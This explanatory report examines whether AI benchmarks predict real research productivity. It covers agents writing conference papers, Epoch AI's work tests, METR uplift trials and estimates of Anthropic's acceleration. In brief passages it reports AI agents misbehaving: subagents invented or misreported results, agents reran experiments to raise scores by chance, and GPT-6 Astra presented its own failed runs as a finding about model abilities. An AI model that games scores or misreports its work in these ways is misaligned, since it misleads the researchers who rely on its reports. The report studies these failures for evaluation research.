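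The agents also got feedback from a subagent, which reviewed each draft seeing only the finished paper and the NeurIPS form, and from three outside AI tools. The subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the criticisms that the human graders later made, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. The TabPFN agent ended up arguing that no alarm based on the model's internal signals could beat one that ignores them. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap", because the agent had tried only a few signals.

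The rules may have encouraged this outcome. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing, much like the coding agents in ImpossibleBench that had no way to flag a faulty test. But the agents writing papers had the time and money to start again.

### Results that would have pleased a metric

The TabPFN agent eventually proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions. On synthetic data, the alarm beat two published methods, scoring 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This would have counted as a success on a benchmark that made the same comparison.

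Nguyen disagreed. On real data, the alarm's score fell to 0.60. The agent had written its own version of one of the rival methods although the original code was public, so the comparison might not have been fair. Other researchers had also already published either the same alarm or one that included it. A careful benchmark builder could have caught the first two problems by using real data and supplying the original code, but the agent would still have received full credit under the metric for somebody else's idea.

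The Personas agent created a similar problem for itself by inventing a poor metric. It measured how strongly a model showed a trait mainly by counting words from a list for that trait. David Africa, the grader from the UK AI Security Institute, pointed out that this is potentially circular, because training a model on cheerful text will raise its count of cheerful words even if little else about the model has changed. Most benchmarks would not have revealed this weakness in the agent, because their builders choose the metric.

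Human graders can also give credit for findings that nobody asked for. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The Personas agent found that training a model only on the *style* of such answers did not have this effect. Africa considered this result significant because it was unexpected, though it did not answer the research question.

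Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught the errors every time. Both agents began with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them, whereas the agents Owen and Bye tested in InnovationEval reran experiments to get higher scores by chance. Perhaps an agent cheats less when it has no score to raise, but the two studies used different models and tasks, so this is only a guess.

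### Creativity or judgment

The paper attributes the agents' shortcomings to poor judgment and a lack of creative problem solving. Some coauthors instead see failures of reasoning, or "epistemic lock-in", in which an agent commits to a belief and can no longer make good use of feedback.

The remedy depends on the diagnosis. If agents only run out of ideas, a person could supply a new one every few days and leave the rest to them, but if they have poor judgment, they would probably waste the new idea too.

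Early in each run, the agents seemed to show poor judgment, dropping good hypotheses after tests too weak to justify it. Later, they knew from the reviews what was wrong but didn't come up with a stronger experiment or another way to frame the question, which looks more like a lack of creativity. Researchers could separate the two by giving an agent one of the authors' own ideas after its first approach fails. If the agent tests the idea properly, it lacked creativity, but if it drops the idea after another tiny experiment, it lacks judgment.

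### The graders and the software

The graders were not blind and had rival papers, which probably influenced them somewhat. Africa complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which the agent had never seen, though Africa would have left this comment out of a real review. Most of Africa's objections, including those to the hand-picked traits and the small training sets, would still apply whatever approach one prefers. The AI reviewer, which had no rival paper, raised several of the same objections. But it never saw a good paper and might have rejected that too, so its agreement isn't independent proof that the graders were right.

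Blind peer review would keep graders from knowing who wrote the paper, and some developers have used it. The company Sakana submitted three AI-written papers to a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But reviewers at large conferences often lack expertise in the exact topic. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

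A human comparison would be a more useful addition. METR could correct for strict maintainers because the same maintainers had also reviewed human code. Kirgis and colleagues can't make such a correction, because no outside researchers spent six days on the same questions, and the original authors had months and used far more GPU time. The agents left so much time and credit unused that their worst mistakes don't look like the result of haste, but a good human team might also have failed to produce an acceptable paper in six days.

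The results also depend on OpenClaw. A bug in it forced 14 restarts of the agent's session in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because the two papers were about equally bad. That argument is rather weak with only two papers, especially since the one with more restarts scored lower.

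Their better evidence is a repeat of the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's agent software. This agent also ran experiments that were too small, made no new contribution and reported a negative result. But it found a real dataset that had changed over time or place in the way the question required, whereas the first agent had used such data only in its final checks, if at all. It managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It had used most of the money before it began to scale up a candidate solution. More credit might therefore have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, though apparently not Claude Opus 4.8.

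Both models are now behind the best available. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say they would like future studies to include "adversarial collaborators" who expect a different result.

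### Two papers and a success rate

Before the experiments, twelve coauthors predicted the results, knowing how the agents would work but not what the questions were. They put the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept at a median of 30%, with answers from below 10% to 95%. Ten of the twelve expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, which is roughly what happened. Nine of the eleven who predicted specific events expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve, and seven expected it to report results selectively. The agents handled the engineering better than predicted, and Kirgis and colleagues found no notable cherry-picking.

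The two rejections alone should not change these forecasts much. If the papers are independent, the chance of two rejections is 49% when each paper has a 30% chance of acceptance, and 90% when each has a 5% chance. The result therefore favors the 5% estimate by less than two to one.

Zero acceptances out of two is also consistent with a true acceptance rate of up to about 78%. The study had five runs, including two pilots that the authors never graded, but they covered the same two questions, so the sample size is still two. To show with 95% confidence that the acceptance rate is below 10%, Kirgis and colleagues would need 29 different papers and a rejection every time. At $3,000 each, the model credit would cost $87,000, well under half the cost of the attempts on the Erdős conjectures. Finding the authors and getting days of their time would be much harder.

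The study is better evidence for claims that don't involve rates. It shows that an agent can run a GPU-heavy research project for days with almost no technical help. The graders' comments and the logs also show in detail how these particular projects failed. We can't tell from them whether agents drop good hypotheses too early in most projects or only in a few, or whether agents would do better on less ambitious questions.

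### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has used the same kind of grading on more ordinary work. For *How close is AI to taking my job*, published in February 2026, researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks that people at Epoch AI had done, mostly from his own job. The agents failed all three.

In October, Epoch AI followed this with a larger test, the first of its Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Six models each got one attempt per task, without human help. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would have.

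The score is the share of Epoch AI's requirements that the output meets, and Epoch AI would hold an employee's work to the same requirements. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't put them 65% of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier requirements, and a manager would have rejected all of the work or sent it back for revision.

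A single unmet requirement can make an experiment's results misleading. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models, but it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check that the experiment ran and produced a table of results would have passed this work, even though a researcher who relied on the table would have drawn a false conclusion.

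Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Kirgis and colleagues found very similar problems with older models and different graders, which makes it less likely that the failures in the shadow evaluations came only from OpenClaw or from the choice of papers.

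The work scores can be compared with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties it.

| Model | Report | Capabilities index | Average on Epoch AI's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
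| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about 174 | 65% |
| Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | about 82% |

The November models are level on the index but 17 points apart on the work tasks. If Epoch AI kept the tasks and grading the same, OpenAI's newer model gained about five points on the index without improving on the work tasks, while Anthropic's improved on both. A company choosing between them by the index would have no reason to prefer either, but one would leave its staff about twice as many unmet requirements to fix as the other.

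The size of the gap is uncertain, because a few tasks can strongly affect the average. Suppose the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points. Over 11 tasks, the average difference then has a standard error of about 9 points, so a gap of 17 is just under two standard errors. The tasks also come from one organization with its own taste. For example, Hong and colleagues criticize a chart by Fable 5.1 as cluttered, but another employer might have liked it or cared less.

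Contamination is less of a worry here than in most benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes a lot of its work, so a model may have seen some of the finished products, but having seen them can't explain why every model fell short.

The finding that no model met the standard on any task depends on how Epoch AI chooses its tasks. It removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Adding one task with a perfect score to the 11 that average 65% would raise the average only to about 68%, but a model would then have met the standard on one task. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models can do them, it could keep reporting that no model meets the standard even as its staff hand over more of their work to AI.

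## Measurements of AI use by working researchers

Epoch AI tested what models produce when nobody helps them. A researcher who uses a model at work can correct it halfway, ignore it, or give it only the parts of a task it does well. The scores of a benchmark meant to predict how much AI will speed up research therefore have to track what people get done when they use the same models for their own work. METR and the AI companies have tried several times to measure this gain, which they call uplift.

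### Developers with and without AI

The best-known experiment is from early 2025 and concerns software. *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (Becker, 2025) describes how METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects to work on 246 issues from their own projects. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

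The developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to make them about 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had saved about 20% of their time. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a saving of nearly 40%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not speed up these developers, although it had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's own tasks. The developers had contributed to their projects for about five years on average, and screen recordings suggested that they lost time explaining things they already knew and checking unreliable output. METR could not establish how much of the delay came from each.

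Some simple arithmetic shows how a capable agent can slow an expert down. Say the agent succeeds with probability s, the developer needs r minutes to instruct it and check its work, and after a failure the developer does the task alone in h minutes. Then:

Expected time with AI = r + (1 − s)h

AI saves time only if the attention it needs takes less time than its success rate multiplied by the time the person would take alone. With an agent that succeeds half the time and needs 12 minutes of attention, a newcomer who would take 60 minutes alone finishes in 42 on average, while a maintainer who would take 20 minutes alone needs 22. The agent's benchmark score would be 50% in both cases.

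An agent can also be more useful than its score suggests. An agent that never completes a research project alone would score zero on a test of whole projects. But if implementation takes 70% of a researcher's hours and the agent does all of it without supervision, the researcher finishes 3.3 times as fast.

### Why the trial is hard to repeat

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In the raw data, developers from the first trial were 18% faster with AI and new recruits were 4% faster, but both estimates had wide confidence intervals.

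Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider these data unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Such developers probably gain more from AI than average. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Task times are also hard to measure when a developer has several agents working on different tasks at once. In its February progress report, METR (2026) nonetheless concluded that newer models speed developers up materially.

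The first trial had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant admits holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. Large, open-ended work also stayed out because it was hard to describe as a neat issue. So even an experiment on people's own work can have unusually tidy tasks.

### Two models, one script

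In its pilot of November 2026, METR avoided the problem of refusals by giving every participant an AI, randomly assigning them either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

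The 1.8 compares two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people are with Fable 5 than with no AI. It is also a ratio of hours, so it can be large even when the results differ little. For example, if people with Opus 4.6 got the script down to ten minutes after 4.4 hours and to nine and a half after eight, Fable 5's lead at 4.4 hours would be only half a minute. Because METR counts active human time, a model that people can leave alone for longer may also look faster even if the job takes just as long by the clock.

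The pilot also somewhat resembles a benchmark. METR chose one problem for all participants and scored them on the script's running time. Participants did not have to decide whether the script was worth speeding up. As evidence about research in general, the pilot has a sample of one task, regardless of how many people attempt it.

An advantage of the fixed task, though, is that METR could run both models on the same script without people and see whether the gap between them stays similar. That would directly check whether an autonomous test predicts uplift, at least for this kind of work.

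### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a whole company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic from August to October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

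METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways to analyze the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

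Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so part of the acceleration is not visible to outsiders.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old pace.

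Outsiders can't check that attribution, so they have to take the 80% largely on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping competitors. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the matter.

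A more basic limitation of the assessment, as evidence on whether benchmarks predict real research, is that its main public measure is an index of benchmark scores. AI may well be helping Anthropic's researchers a great deal, but the index reflects this only through models' higher test scores. If the tests don't measure judgment, models' judgment could improve more slowly than their scores without the index showing it. GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points on the Epoch index but showed no gain on Epoch AI's own work, which suggests that this can happen.

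Models could double the pace of research without being able to do it alone. METR (2026) judged in September that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's published estimate was slightly lower than METR's. Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

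Anthropic also publishes much larger numbers. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. It also reports that, on an internal test of making training code faster, models went from a threefold speed-up in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Nobody had audited these figures, which Anthropic released days after filing to go public.

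Investors like to hear that AI is speeding up research, but Anthropic may also have reasons to be cautious about announcing a twofold acceleration, because that is a threshold in its safety policy. After reviewing the August report, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

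METR (2026) tried to estimate how much the eightfold increase in code raised researchers' overall productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic model gives a 2.8-fold increase (8 to the power of 0.5). If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Both calculations assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, but AI-written code may be wordier.

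Staff estimates are even less reliable. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, an earlier model, mentioned a fourfold productivity gain, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that it is unclear what the company meant. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

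OpenAI's programmers have left more public records of their work. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed to do the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained work estimated to take that engineer more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the contributors would have built less or built it differently.

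Data on users outside the companies also shows which parts of research people hand to AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. All three are affiliated with OpenAI, and how often people use a tool for a task doesn't show how much it helps. But if reading is a large part of the benefit, an offline coding test wouldn't measure it.

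### What is twice as fast

A researcher's estimate of working three times as fast with AI depends on which work they have in mind. METR (2026) distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before AI, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in value, which it expects to lie between the other two.

Suppose a researcher spends eight hours a week designing experiments and two making plots. AI then makes plotting ten times faster but doesn't help with design. The same work now takes 8.2 hours instead of ten, an uplift of 1.2. But because plots are now so quick to make, the researcher changes the split to seven hours on design and three on plots. Without AI, those three hours of plotting would have taken 30, so the new week would have taken 37 hours, an uplift of 3.7. The second figure overstates the gain in productivity, because most of the extra plots were not worth making before.

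Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers need far more than a twofold uplift to double the speed of their company's progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve through both more training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must supply all the extra progress. Assuming methods previously supplied between half and two-thirds of progress, they must now improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

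Second, finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as labor. If both matter equally and computing power stays on its old path, labor has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, or a factor of 4 to 9. Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required uplift keeps growing. Cotra roughly estimates that the required uplift today is 10.

Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra thinks fits surprisingly well, though it might be a coincidence. Developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had cut their time to 80% when it had raised it to 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would turn 12 into 8, which is within Cotra's range of 4 to 9, but a range this wide would also have fitted many other answers. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same, and staff who are thinking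 of the new tasks they do with AI could be further off.

### Similar numbers and real agreement

METR's pilot gave 1.8 and the assessment's index gave 1.9, but these numbers measure different things. The first compares the hours people need when using each of two models, and the second compares the growth of test scores in two periods. If METR had used a model from 2024 instead of Opus 4.6, the pilot would probably have given a much larger number, while the figure for Anthropic would have stayed the same.

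The same caution applies when a benchmark seems to match a field result. A model may score twice as high as its predecessor, 40% against 20%, and people who use it may happen to work twice as fast. If the benchmark's builders measured scores from a baseline of 10% instead of zero, the new model's score would be three times its predecessor's, though neither model had changed.

Measuring several models both ways would give better evidence. A test with no predictive value would rank two models correctly half the time, but five models only once in 120 times.

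In June 2026, a US government export-control order accidentally created a comparison of this kind by cutting off Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks. Developers who had used it in Claude Code mostly went back to Claude Opus 4.8, and Yining Hua of Harvard studied how their work changed. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Hua's paper, the rate at which they got changes merged barely moved. Five model upgrades during 2026 brought no reliable increase either, although adopting a coding agent for the first time had a much larger effect.

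This seems to conflict with METR's pilot, where a better model saved people nearly half their time. But the gap between models was probably smaller here, because Opus 4.8 is newer than the Opus 4.6 that METR used. Developers may also have postponed harder work until Fable 5 came back, or used the better model to write better changes instead of more of them. And if colleagues can review only so many changes a week, programming faster mostly lengthens the review queue. The pilot had no review queue, because METR only needed to time the script.

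## Surveys and task inventories: checking a test against real research

A test that covers only programming leaves out the time colleagues need to review changes, so it can exaggerate how much a better model helps. Test builders can anticipate such a gap only if they know what researchers do, how long each part takes and which parts delay the rest. There is little data on this, and most of it comes from asking people.

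### Eight researchers in 2024

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes one-hour interviews with the eight researchers whose remarks went into the sparse attention project above. Four had helped develop large language models at leading companies or in major open-source projects. The others worked on post-training, model design or interpretability, and two of the eight were graduate students.

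They described research as a loop of four stages. Researchers first create hypotheses, which includes choosing a direction and planning particular experiments. They then design the experiments, mostly by writing, speeding up and debugging code. Next they run the experiments, which on a large cluster involves dividing up computing time and watching for failures. Finally, they analyze the results, and this leads to new hypotheses. A surprising result or a bug can start a smaller loop inside the larger one. Most of the eight also mentioned reading other people's work and talking to colleagues.

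All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on coding and debugging. They thought the rest would be harder for several reasons, including unreliable output, open-ended planning and the need for new ideas. They disagreed about the pace: two expected little more than better coding assistants, four expected substantial help but little full automation, and two thought that agents would carry out whole experiments from a description in ordinary language. The optimists look most accurate so far. Two years after these predictions, OpenAI stated that its agents can handle well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, as Jungco (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

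Owen also showed the researchers two test tasks in development. In one, an agent had to add sparse attention to an existing model, train it further and report its performance. In the other, it had to fix a bug in GPU code. Five researchers thought that an agent capable of the first kind of work would significantly speed up AI research, and six thought so about the second. But they differed widely on how much of their own work the first task represented. One said such an agent would automate 60% of their time, while another said the task represented "hours or days in a multi-month project".

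When asked how they would design evaluations, five of the eight suggested measuring how much more researchers get done with AI tools. They also wanted tests of tedious work, such as monitoring training runs and reproducing intermittent bugs, and of open-ended work, such as raising a model's score by any available means. One suggested taking an obscure bug from a programming forum and inventing a similar one, but conceded that a model might remember the original and apply the same reasoning. Another recommended tracking how researchers spend their time before deciding what to test.

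### An O\*NET for AI research

Economists who study automation have a standard source, O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks and skills involved in about 1,000 occupations. They use it, for example, to estimate what fraction of American workers have jobs that language models could affect.

Epoch AI considers O\*NET too coarse for tracking AI research. The closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first of its 15 tasks, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", would cover almost anything an AI researcher does at a desk.

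As a replacement, Epoch AI proposes the inventory of more than sixty tasks mentioned earlier. Its six categories follow the research cycle: choosing a direction, designing an approach, building code and datasets, running experiments, analyzing results, and communicating them. Each category has subcategories, which for "Run" are monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI split a task in two if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times, and went into more detail on tasks that require taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method.

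Each task also has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task but a person directs most of the work. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Epoch AI hopes to use an improved version of the inventory to track the share of automated tasks over time, survey researchers about how much AI helps them with each task, and sort companies' records of AI use by task.

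According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI has already used Epoch AI's six categories to classify what its coding agents did between January and August 2026. Agent use grew across the stages of research, but high-level planning remained rare. This seems to confirm what Owen's researchers expected. However, planning also takes up few of a human researcher's hours, so agents would rarely do it even if people delegated every kind of work equally. Interpreting OpenAI's finding requires knowing how much time its researchers spend on planning.

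Epoch AI's inventory can't supply that number, because its staff compiled the list from earlier literature and brainstorming and chose the ratings themselves. If AI automated thirty of the sixty tasks, that could be a tenth of the work or nearly all of it. *The O\*NET Work-Activity Taxonomy for Knowledge Work Agents* also warns against treating task counts as a measure of work. It sorts 1,732 O\*NET task statements under analysis and 992 under design, but these counts don't show how much analysis or design people do.

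### Where time shares could come from

The largest relevant survey, which METR (2026) ran between February and April, asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students, how they divide their working time. METR had not analyzed these answers when it published the survey in May, and they may need a lot of cleaning. The most common problem by far in METR's data quality checks was a logically impossible division of time, where a person's *minimum* estimates for their activities added up to at least 150% of their working time. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so those who did may be unusual.

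Other figures come from much smaller groups. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) breaks down roughly 80 hours of researcher time on one ten-day project in which AI agents produced all the content. Building and operating the software pipeline took 52.5% of the time, and framing the problem took 10%. For *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), reviewers estimated how long people would need for a biomedical machine learning study. Their average was 37 working days. Reading the literature and writing the paper made up about 39% of that, more than modeling and feature engineering combined (31%). But the total estimates ranged from 5 to 90 days, so the reviewers evidently had very different studies in mind.

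*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that records a researcher's screen and uses AI to classify the activity. The categories include eight kinds of ordinary research work, such as designing experiments and attending meetings, and three kinds of work with AI, such as reviewing its output. This would avoid totals of 150%, but it would miss a researcher solving a problem on a walk, and staff may not want their employer to have the recordings.

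The results of any of these methods depend on how terms are defined. One of Owen's researchers estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, but only if debugging includes everything after the code first fails to work.

Agent logs are easier to collect, but they can't replace records of people. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) breaks down how research agents spent their time improving AI systems. In six runs on mathematics problems, waiting and having work graded took 76% to 91% of the elapsed time. An agent may write in minutes code that would take a person a day, then wait as long as the person would for the training run.

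### A check in seven steps

A builder or reader who wants to know how well a test represents research could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a population of researchers, list their activities and estimate how much time each takes.
2. Assign every test task to the activities it requires.
3. Report which activities the test leaves out, and what share of the time they take up.
4. Have practising researchers rate how realistic the tasks are, without knowing where each one came from.
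5. Give the same tasks to people who know the project and to equally skilled people who don't.
6. Run agents on matched pairs of tasks, one natural and one artificial.
7. Compare models' scores with what researchers later achieve with those models.

The rules for assigning tasks to activities make a big difference. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used a language model to assign more than 10,000 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to O\*NET's 41 general work activities. Two people checked a sample of 90 tasks and agreed with the model about 90% of the time. Together, the benchmarks covered 35 of the 41 activities. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) mapped 452 benchmarks to the same list but found only 24 activities covered.

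The choice of benchmarks explains part of the difference. Both figures are also rather generous, because an activity counts as covered if it has a single task or benchmark. The mapping in *Meta-Benchmarks* places MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, under "Assisting and Caring for Others". Only two benchmarks cover "Developing Objectives and Strategies", and one of them is the American bar exam. Wang and colleagues point out that a task can be relevant to a kind of work without being representative of it. A stricter rule would count a task only if an agent has to carry out the activity to succeed. Under that rule, a task with a fixed question and metric wouldn't cover choosing a question, even if its instructions explain why the question matters.

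For the realism ratings, builders could write up real requests from researchers in the same format as the test tasks, mix the two, and ask raters which are real. A rater who gets 26 or more of 40 descriptions right is probably not guessing, since luck would produce that result only about 4% of the time. The builders would have to remove names and other giveaways from the real requests but keep the vague wording and references to earlier work, because those are part of what they are testing. They would also need raters from several kinds of laboratory, since even Owen's eight researchers disagreed widely about the sparse attention task.

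If a task depends on knowledge of a project, people who know the project should finish faster than newcomers. METR's maintainers, for example, were several times as fast as its contractors. If both groups take equally long, the task probably doesn't require that knowledge, which suggests that its builders removed some of the context real work depends on.

Matched pairs of tasks show how much one artificial feature changes the score. A benchmark builder might take twenty real problems and make a second version of each with tidied code, keeping the question, budget and grading the same. As with any benchmark, the number of problems matters more than the number of runs, so running a handful of pairs many times would not be enough.

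The most direct check is to compare test scores with later results in the field, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. Newer models score higher on nearly every test, and researchers also get more done with them. Any two measures that rise over time will correlate, so even a spelling test might appear to predict research productivity. Test builders should therefore compare models released at about the same time and publish their predictions before anyone collects the field results.

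### Seven activities out of ten

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a team that trains language models spends 100 days on a project. Everyone records their hours, and once a day the team notes which unfinished activity is delaying the project. The test has 40 tasks.

| Activity | Share of hours worked | Days it held up the project | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading papers | 8% | 4 | 2 |
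| Choosing what to work on | 5% | 22 | 0 |
| Designing experiments | 7% | 6 | 2 |
| Writing code | 28% | 6 | 20 |
| Debugging | 20% | 7 | 8 |
| Preparing data | 9% | 3 | 4 |
| Running small experiments | 6% | 3 | 3 |
| Getting large training runs to work | 6% | 20 | 0 |
| Interpreting results | 6% | 28 | 0 |
| Writing up | 5% | 1 | 1 |

The test covers seven of the ten activities, and those seven take up 83% of the team's hours, so its builders could reasonably call it broad. But the same seven activities held up the project on only 30 of the 100 days.

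Suppose an agent can do everything the test covers, instantly and perfectly. The team's workload falls to 17% of what it was, so its members might report being six times as productive. But the project still takes 70 days, so it is only 1.4 times as fast as before.

A more realistic agent might succeed at 90% of the work in each covered activity, both in the test and on the job. Its success rate on the other three activities is untested and could be anything from 0% to 100%. Weighted by hours, its overall success rate on the job lies between 75% and 92%, so the test score of 90% is a decent estimate. Weighted by the days each activity held up the project, it lies between 27% and 97%, a range too wide for the test score to be much use as an estimate. If builders publish the uncovered shares, readers can calculate these limits and see how large the coverage error could be.

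The record of delays also has weaknesses. Several activities can hold up a project on the same day, and a team may blame a slow training run when the real problem was a badly chosen experiment. Better tools would also change the delays. If code took minutes to write, the team might settle some arguments about a puzzling result by running another experiment, and interpretation would then delay the project for fewer than 28 days.

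Measuring hours and delays would miss some important decisions. Choosing the wrong topic may take only an afternoon and delay nothing, but it can waste the following three months. One of Owen's researchers called the choice of topic "such high leverage" for this reason. Builders could therefore ask researchers to go through finished projects and name the decisions that mattered most, though these judgments would be subjective.

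### Whose work, and in which year

An inventory from one kind of laboratory may not suit another. In Owen's interviews, people who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate activity, while those involved in large-scale training described it as a major challenge. One kept a big spreadsheet to schedule the training jobs. A test without cluster work could be fairly representative of a doctoral student's research but leave out an important part of an AI company's.

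Interviewing more people doesn't make a sample representative if they come from a narrow circle. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to take part in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 25 agreed. Ten came through professional connections or other participants' recommendations, and seven were chosen because they had published on subjects such as AI self-improvement. This is a sensible way to find people with informed views on automation, as the study set out to do, but they are not a representative sample of AI researchers. Academics in the study were more skeptical of explosive AI progress than researchers at the leading companies. Differences in their daily work might explain some of that, though the interviews did not test this.

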